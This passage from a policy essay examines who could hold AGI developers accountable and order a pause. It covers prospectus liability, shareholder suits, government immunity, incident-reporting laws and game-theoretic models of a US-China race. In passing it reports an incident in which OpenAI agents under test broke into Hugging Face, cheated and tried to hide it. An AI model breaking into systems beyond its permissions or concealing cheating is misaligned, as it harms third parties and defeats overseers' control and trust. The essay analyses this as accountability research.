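Anthropic had been more reassuring in August, when it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in a private version of the same report that it was "plausible" the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them, which probably made Anthropic's lawyers more careful in November. But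 the company also had three more months of evidence by then, so the stock market rules may not explain the whole change.

Those rules also have limits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a standard notice on its cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Mowshowitz complains that the company mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly and played it down. A prospectus is meant for people deciding whether to buy shares, who can make that decision without knowing much about the risks to everyone else.

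#### What Anthropic held back

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside Anthropic for more than eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

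The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason, and people worried about an AI race should take it seriously, but it means that a company that depends on public trust decides what the public may see. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence Anthropic had used for its own decision about the threshold.

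METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. An earlier METR review had weaker terms. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it removed nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Public listing doesn't explain METR's access, since OpenAI also gave METR access while privately held.

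#### Shareholder suits

Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf when directors ignore a serious danger. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people, shareholders accused the directors of failing to monitor safety. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million in a 2021 settlement, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety experience. The money went to Boeing, and the families of the dead had to bring their own claims.

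Companies can make such suits harder to bring. Since 2025, Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, has let listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the company before suing on its behalf. At SpaceX's first-day value, 3% would be about $59 billion. Voting helps ordinary investors even less, because founders can outvote them at most of the listed developers. Anthropic's trust can remove most of the directors, but, as Morley and colleagues explain, it is a "purpose trust" with no beneficiaries. A person harmed by Claude therefore couldn't ask a court to make the trustees use that power.

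### A national project

If the agents had escaped from a federal laboratory, the agency running it would have had no general duty to tell the public that its AI had attacked someone else. Agencies do have to tell Congress within seven days about a major breach of their own computer systems. Hugging Face would have noticed the intrusion, but might have blamed a foreign government.

The department's inspector general could investigate, and in principle has much better access than METR had. But the secretary of defense can stop an inspector general's investigation to protect national security, as long as he tells Congress. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. President Trump removed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In September 2025, a judge ruled that he had broken the law but didn't reinstate them.

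Congressional committees could hold hearings on a US government project and cut its budget, if their members knew enough about it. Most of Congress knew nothing of the Manhattan Project. Voters could punish the president, but only every four years, and a second-term president can't run again.

#### Suing the government

The US government can't be sued unless Congress has agreed to it. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, Congress let people sue the government for negligence by federal employees, with several exceptions. The most important one covers "discretionary functions", decisions in which officials weigh policy. Another covers injuries in a foreign country, even if an official in Washington caused them. A clinic in Nairobi that lost its records because of an American government AI couldn't sue under the Act. The Act also rules out punitive damages, and officials normally can't be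 sued personally for negligence while doing their jobs.

*Allen v. United States* shows how much the discretionary exception can cover. Between 1951 and 1962 the government exploded about 100 nuclear bombs above ground in Nevada, and the wind carried fallout over towns in Utah, Nevada and Arizona. Officials told residents they were in no danger. Nearly 1,200 people later sued over cancers and deaths. In 1984 a federal judge tried 24 claims as test cases, found that the government had negligently failed to warn residents or measure their exposure, and ruled for ten of the families. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 1987. It held that officials had made policy choices about how to run the tests and what to tell the public, and that courts couldn't review those choices even if the officials had been careless.

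Congress apologised in the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 and offered $50,000 to people who had lived downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada and developed certain cancers. Claimants didn't have to prove that fallout had caused their illness, so those who qualified got paid far more easily than they would have in court. But the law left out families in New Mexico who had lived near the first atomic test in July 1945. Congress didn't add them until July 2025, when most of those who had been adults at the time of the test had died.

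Decisions about how to test an AI look a lot like decisions about how to test a bomb. But the exception doesn't protect the government when officials break a mandatory rule, because they have no discretion to do so. In 1988 the Supreme Court let the family of a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine sue the government, because officials had allegedly licensed the vaccine without test data that their own rules required. If Congress ordered a national project to isolate certain tests from the internet and staff ignored the order, victims would have a much better case.

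People harmed by a government AGI project might be unable to prove that the government was at fault. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three engineers killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The air force refused because the plane had carried secret equipment, and the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment. An AGI project would have far more real secrets than that plane, so judges would find it even harder to tell which documents officials were withholding out of embarrassment.

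A national project has one clear advantage over a company in that the government won't go bankrupt. Congress has paid more than $2.6 billion under the 1990 law. Congress could also waive immunity when it sets up the project, instead of leaving victims to lobby for decades.

### A company owned by governments

Victims could sue Bostrom's AGI Corp like any other company, because a company doesn't gain immunity when many governments hold small stakes in it. A jointly governed body like Intelsat could be harder to sue. The United States gives many international organisations the same immunity from suit that it gives foreign governments, and their founding treaties can give them more. In 1991 a federal appeals court even protected the privately owned COMSAT from a competitor's antitrust claims over its role in Intelsat.

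*Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) narrowed this protection. The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that lends to businesses, had lent $450 million for a coal power plant in Gujarat, India. Fishermen and farmers complained that the plant had polluted the air and water they depended on. The corporation's own watchdog had criticised its supervision of the project but couldn't award compensation, so the fishermen and farmers sued in Washington, where the corporation has its headquarters. The corporation claimed complete immunity, but the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to one that international organisations have only the immunity that foreign governments have today, which doesn't cover many commercial activities.

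The villagers still lost, because lower courts decided that their case was mainly about what had happened in India, so the exception for commercial activity in the United States didn't apply. If a jointly owned AGI project damaged a company in Kenya, an American court might dismiss the company's suit for the same reason, and a treaty could rule out such suits altogether. The victims would then have to persuade their own government to complain to the governments that owned the project. Those governments could remove the project's managers, but people in a country outside the project couldn't vote for any of those governments.

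Governments could write a better rule into the treaty. Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches a spacecraft must pay for damage it causes on the ground, even if no one was careless. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million within about three years. Canada recovered only half its claim, but it did not have to prove negligence by engineers whose records it would never have seen.

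### Reporting laws

Several governments now require AI developers to report serious incidents. These laws apply to private and listed companies alike, so whether a company is listed matters less.

| Law | Main reporting duty | Would it bind a federal project? |
|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
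| **New York's RAISE Act**, from January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
| **Illinois's SB 315**, from January 2027 | Similar to the other two, with annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| **EU AI Act** | Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Not if the AI was only for defence or national security |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports the New York deadline, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audit rule.

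The California law might not have covered the July break-in. It defines a critical safety incident mostly by death, injury or catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Greenblatt found that the agents had tried to hide their cheating but had rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, so lawyers could argue either way. The European law has a different gap, because it generally exempts research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI's agents were in a test.

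States can't regulate the federal government's operations unless Congress clearly allows it. In 2022 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for sick contract workers at the Hanford plutonium site to claim compensation, because the law singled out the federal government and its contractors. California's legislators also excluded "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. A company in a partnership with the government might still have to obey a state law that applied equally to everyone, at least for work at its own sites. At a plant the government owned, the company could probably claim the government's immunity from state law. The European Union could apply its law if the US government sold the AI to European customers, but it would struggle to fine a foreign government.

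Nationalisation would therefore cancel most of the reporting duties that legislators have just created. Congress would have to pass a new law to replace them, which could require classified reports to a committee or an independent board.

### Paying afterwards or asking first

The threat of having to pay makes people careful only if they expect to pay. Suppose a project has a probability *p* of causing harm worth *H*. If it has assets worth *A*, and a court would make it pay with probability *d*, the expected cost to the project is

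*p* × *d* × (the smaller of *H* and *A*)

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing a $20 trillion disaster, and there is an even chance that a court would hold it liable. The expected harm to the world is $200 billion, but the company's expected cost is only $5 billion because it can lose no more than it is worth. If it cared only about money, it would refuse to spend $10 billion on a precaution that removed the danger. A government's assets hardly limit what it can pay, but immunity and secrecy can reduce its chance of being held liable to almost zero, and taxpayers would pay rather than the officials who took the risk. If the disaster killed everyone, or left the AI's owner in control of the courts, nobody would pay anything.

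The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy. When a company's AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. The Hugging Face break-in is a good candidate, because it did limited damage but revealed a failure of control. The remedy would work only if such accidents came before a catastrophe and judges could roughly estimate a risk on which experts disagree. It wouldn't work against a national project unless Congress changed the ban on punitive damages against the government.

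Approval in advance doesn't depend on anyone surviving to sue. Governments already require it for new medicines, airliners and nuclear reactors, where a mistake can kill many people before a court hears the first case. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends safety cases and an independent veto for a national AGI project, and these would work in much the same way for a company.

There are good arguments against requiring a licence. Officials who approve something dangerous get the blame, while those who delay something useful rarely do, so they tend to be too cautious. They also depend on the developer for information. American regulators, for example, certified the 737 Max after leaving much of the work to Boeing's own employees. A licence could also protect large companies from smaller rivals that can't afford the paperwork. These drawbacks are easier to accept for the few most advanced systems than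 for AI in general, especially if one thinks the harm might be permanent.

Independent approval is hardest to arrange when the government owns the project. The Atomic Energy Commission built nuclear weapons, ran the Nevada tests and told people downwind that they were safe. It also both promoted and licensed civilian nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. A company's regulator has a separate budget and boss, but it would be less independent if the government owned shares in the company.

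The approving body would have to check training and testing as well as releases, because most of the agents in July ran on an internal model that OpenAI hadn't released. To do that, it would need people inside the company. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that even a very small team can follow a company's research closely. But METR was there by invitation and couldn't have ordered Anthropic to stop.

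## How rival states would react, and whether the project could slow down

A developer that stops work to fix a safety problem has to think about the competitors that carry on. The US government could order every American company to stop, but not Chinese companies. How carefully anyone can build AGI therefore depends partly on what rival governments do.

Supporters of a national project, such as Aschenbrenner, expect it to guard its secrets better and build a longer lead, which would give the United States time to work on safety. Bostrom expects foreign governments that own part of an AGI company to have less reason to race against it, since they would share its profits and have some votes. One objection is that no great power would rely on shares in a foreign company for its security.

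Bostrom accepts much of this. He thinks a country like China might run its own project even if it had invested heavily in an American one and trusted the Americans to respect its shares, because the US government might refuse to sell its best AI abroad. He claims only that the shares might make China's effort smaller or less urgent, and that a national project or a privately held company would give China a stronger reason to compete.

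### Teams that trade safety for speed

Long before Bostrom proposed open global investment, he co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions, but this makes a disaster more likely if it wins.

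In the model, how much risk a team will take depends on its enmity, *e*, which measures how much it minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. If one of *n* equally careful teams cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a risk that costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the cost when

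*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If that figure is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own skill, and when it knows every team's. The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 1, which means a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as by going from the lowest skill to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
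|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **2** | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5** | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| **5** | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity both usually make a disaster more likely. Extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill, because a reckless, unskilled team is then less likely to win. A national project would reduce the number of teams, but it could also increase enmity if it frightened China. Merging five teams with an enmity of 0.5 into two with an enmity of 1 lowers the risk only from 60% to 50% if no team knows any team's skill, including its own, and doesn't lower it at all if every team's skill is known to all.

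The race is more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities. A team that knows it is unskilled has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. This could count against a listed company, which has to publish more than a secret project does. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

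Shared ownership would work by reducing enmity between countries. "Racing to the Precipice" suggests doing this through joint projects and shared discoveries, and shares might have a similar effect. If two countries each see the other's victory as being as bad as a disaster, and each then gets a stake in the other's project that makes up for a fifth of the loss, enmity falls from 1 to 0.8. The risk of disaster then falls from 50% to about 38% if the countries know nothing about either side's skill, and from 67% to 59% if they know both sides' skill.

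That would be valuable, but Bostrom's plan would achieve less, because China would own part of an American company while the United States might own nothing in China. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to a promise by AI developers to share extraordinary profits. Such a promise wouldn't require anyone to buy shares.

### How large a stake a rival would need

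An example with invented numbers shows how large a stake might have to be. An American company is ahead, and a rival state must decide whether to race it. If the rival races, both sides cut corners, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that leaves nobody with anything. If they avoid catastrophe, the rival has a 30% chance of winning. If the rival stands down, the company can take more care, and the risk of catastrophe falls to 5%.

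If the total value of AGI is 1 and the rival owns a share *s* of the company, standing down is worth 0.95*s* to the rival. If it would forfeit its shares by racing, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24, so it needs a stake above about 25% to prefer standing down. If it could race and keep its shares, it would profit even when the company won. Racing would then be worth 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.7*s*), and the rival would need a stake above about 62% to prefer standing down.

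Bostrom suggests one country might hold up to 20%, which is below both figures. The lower figure also depends on a rule that a government loses its shares if it races. The United States would presumably judge whether China had broken that rule, and taking the shares would look much like the expropriation Bostrom wants to rule out. If China thought it had an even chance of losing its shares whatever it did, the 25% would double to 50%.

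The example leaves out the value of survival and the fear of a stronger enemy. Suppose the rival's leaders value survival, apart from any profits, as much as the whole of AGI. Or suppose they expect the United States to dominate them militarily if it wins, and they consider that a loss equal to half of AGI's value.

| What the rival cares about | Stake needed if racing forfeits the shares | Stake needed if it keeps them |
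|---|---|---|
| **Profits only** | 25% | 62% |
| **Profits and survival** | 9% | 23% |
| **Profits and military fear** | 46% | No stake is enough |
| **All three** | 30% | 73% |

Convincing the rival's leaders that a race could kill them may therefore do more than selling them shares. If they valued survival at more than 1.6 times the prize, they would stand down without owning any shares. Military fears are much harder to ease with shares, since dividends don't protect a country from an enemy's weapons.

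A longer American lead would also make it easier to persuade rivals with shares. If a rival that cared only about profits expected to win 10% of the time instead of 30%, it would need only about 8% of the shares to give up its own project, or 35% if it could keep its shares while competing. Bostrom similarly thinks that rivals might give up their projects if the American lead were so large that competing was obviously futile, or if the danger of a race were overwhelmingly clear.

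A rival may struggle to tell how large the American lead is, because companies don't release all their best models. OpenAI, for example, was running an unreleased model when its agents broke into Hugging Face. A government that doesn't know how far behind it is can easily believe it could still win.

### Whether a national project would lengthen the lead

Going faster could make a race safer. Davidson and Hadshar explain in their note for Forethought that a larger lead would let the United States slow down later, when the AI became dangerous. Pooling the computing power of the United States and its allies in one project might create such a lead.

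But they list several things that could cancel the gain. China might respond by merging its own projects, and might do so more efficiently. A single American project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies. China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes much of the world's advanced chips.

Davidson and Hadshar are also unsure whether one project would be safer from spies. Spies would have fewer security systems to break into, and the project would have more money to spend on each. But it would be a much more attractive target, thieves might strike before its defences were ready, and a very large project could have more staff and buildings to guard than the separate companies had. They expect centralising to protect models better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to steal them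 and would try harder. The government could also require separate companies to meet high security standards.

Their best guess is that a merger would intensify the race with China and do little to help the United States win it. They stress that this is very uncertain and could be wrong if, for instance, China lacked the chips to speed up.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China isn't obviously behaving, at least in public, as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first, and that talk of a race comes largely from Americans, some of them in the AI industry. If they're right, the US could start a race by announcing a new Manhattan Project to win it. Their evidence can't rule out a secret Chinese programme, but the largest data centres would be hard to hide.

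Rendall and colleagues also question Aschenbrenner's plan to build a healthy lead and then use it for safety. The plan assumes that China wouldn't attack before the United States succeeded, and that an American government with the lead would choose to use it this way. They especially doubt the second assumption, because the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be under control.

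### The Manhattan Trap

Supporters of a race to superintelligence assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

Their most original point is that the project could provoke a war. If China could steal the American work, it would keep up and the project would have gained little. If it couldn't, it would face the loss of its nuclear deterrent and might attack the data centres before that happened. The United States could avoid this only if China didn't understand the danger, didn't know how far the project had got, or thought it could still win. If China didn't understand the danger, the United States would have no need to race. The project would be very difficult to hide because of its size. And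 if China thought it could win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

They add that AI could give a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely quickly, which is also when people would be most likely to lose control of it. Even a successful project would give a few Americans great power over everyone else in the country.

Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if the other does. They reject the usual comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each cell lists the US payoff first and China's second.

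| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **The United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If *p* is the chance that China holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above one in nine, so even very imperfect inspections could be good enough. But this threshold depends heavily on valuing winning alone at 2. If winning alone were worth 9, the United States would need to be more than 50% sure that China would hold back, and if it were worth more than 10, the United States would face a prisoner's dilemma. People who think superintelligence would be easy to control, and who trust the American government with it, will put the value of winning much higher than 2.

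*The Manhattan Trap* also contains an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. A government that considers both outcomes equally terrible will build it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues instead that a catastrophe that would hit everyone cancels out of each side's calculation, leaving only the fear of being beaten. This is correct if one side's restraint doesn't reduce the danger. In the example of the rival state with shares, if the risk were 20% whether or not it raced, a rival interested only in profits would need a 30% stake to stand down, or the whole company if it could race and keep its shares. But Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025)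 that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If they are right, restraint by one side can reduce the danger.

The danger of a preventive attack is probably the weakest part of Katzke and Futerman's case. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, and they expect many politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would be more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

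Ownership could affect how easily the two countries check on each other. Inspectors looking for forbidden AI training may learn military secrets, and that risk is a common reason for governments to refuse arms control. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training centres away from military computers. This gives either kind of company a modest advantage, because a company with civilian data centres could do it more easily than a secret defence project. Katzke and Futerman admit that inspections would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

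### The talks between the United States and China in 2026

President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI at three summits in 2026. They signed nothing after the first round in May, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In September they agreed to set up an AI safety channel and to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

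Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The leaders' public positions differed more, to judge by Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

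The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology days before the summit. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry was threatening countermeasures, although the Chinese account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved after the summit.

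The talks show that the two governments can agree on something, which is mildly encouraging for people who see a trust dilemma. But the reported terms don't limit how fast either country may develop AI, so neither gave up any advantage in the race. The terms also suggest that Bostrom's offer of shares is far from current policy, since the US government won't sell China its best chips and is therefore unlikely to invite China to buy a fifth of its leading AI company.

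### Who could order a pause

A pause could mean holding back a finished model or stopping the training of new ones. Safety research could continue in either case, and would probably be the purpose of the pause.

| | National project | Privately held company | Globally owned company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could order a pause** | The president, the director, or a safety board with a legal veto | The chief executive, the board or the host government | The same, and foreign governments if they held shutdown keys |
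| **Who could overrule it** | The president, unless the law protected the board's veto | The board could overrule the chief executive; staff, investors and suppliers could put pressure on both | The board, and whoever has the votes to replace it |
| **Who could carry on** | Foreign projects, and any American companies left outside | American and foreign competitors | The same, or only foreign ones if the government licensed a single company |

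A president could stop a national project with one order but would be under strong pressure not to. Davidson and Hadshar point out that if the government had merged the companies to beat China, slowing down at the crucial moment could be politically harder, even if the US had a larger lead. A safety board would help only if the president couldn't ignore it.

A private company's leaders could decide just as quickly. At OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee can also halt a release. But in November 2023, employees and investors defeated OpenAI's board even though they had no legal power to overrule it, and a long pause would cost both groups a lot of money.

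At a globally owned company with equal votes, shareholders who wanted the income could replace a board that paused development for too long. Founders who control the votes, as Anthropic's could, could resist those shareholders, but they could also refuse to pause when shareholders wanted them to. Foreign governments with shutdown keys could stop the computers but couldn't force anyone to restart them.

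The host government could order a privately held or a globally owned company to pause. Making a reluctant company resume work would be harder, but the government might not need to if another company would do the work. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

How long a pause could last depends on who else stops. Suppose a company is one month ahead of its nearest American competitor and three months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If it pauses alone, the American competitor catches up in a month. If the government stops every American developer, China catches up in three months. A national project that absorbed every American company would also have three months, so nationalisation would add little time if the government were willing to make private companies pause. Under any of the three models, a longer pause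 would need China's cooperation unless the United States accepted losing its lead.

If one lab slowed down, its competitors might choose to slow down a little too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three labs that each put half of their computing power into making AI more capable, and assumed a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one lab almost stopped this research, the other two would cut their share only to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. If all three almost stopped, the risk would fall to 6%. The figures depend on Gan's assumptions, and the model leaves out foreign competitors, but they show why a company might doubt that pausing alone was worthwhile.

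Apart from any effect on China, shared ownership could make it easier to slow down by reducing competition between labs. In Gan's model, labs race mainly because each wants the prize for itself. An investor who owned an equal part of every lab wouldn't care which one won, and would prefer that they all slow down. But such investors would need enough votes to control the companies, and competition law might forbid the companies from agreeing on a slower pace.

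The American companies haven't agreed to a pause. In September 2026, five leading AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord at the White House that commits them to safety controls and outside audits. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary and doesn't limit the speed of development. If the US government ordered a pause, it could tell China through the new safety channel, but none of the reported agreements gives either country a way to check that the other has stopped.
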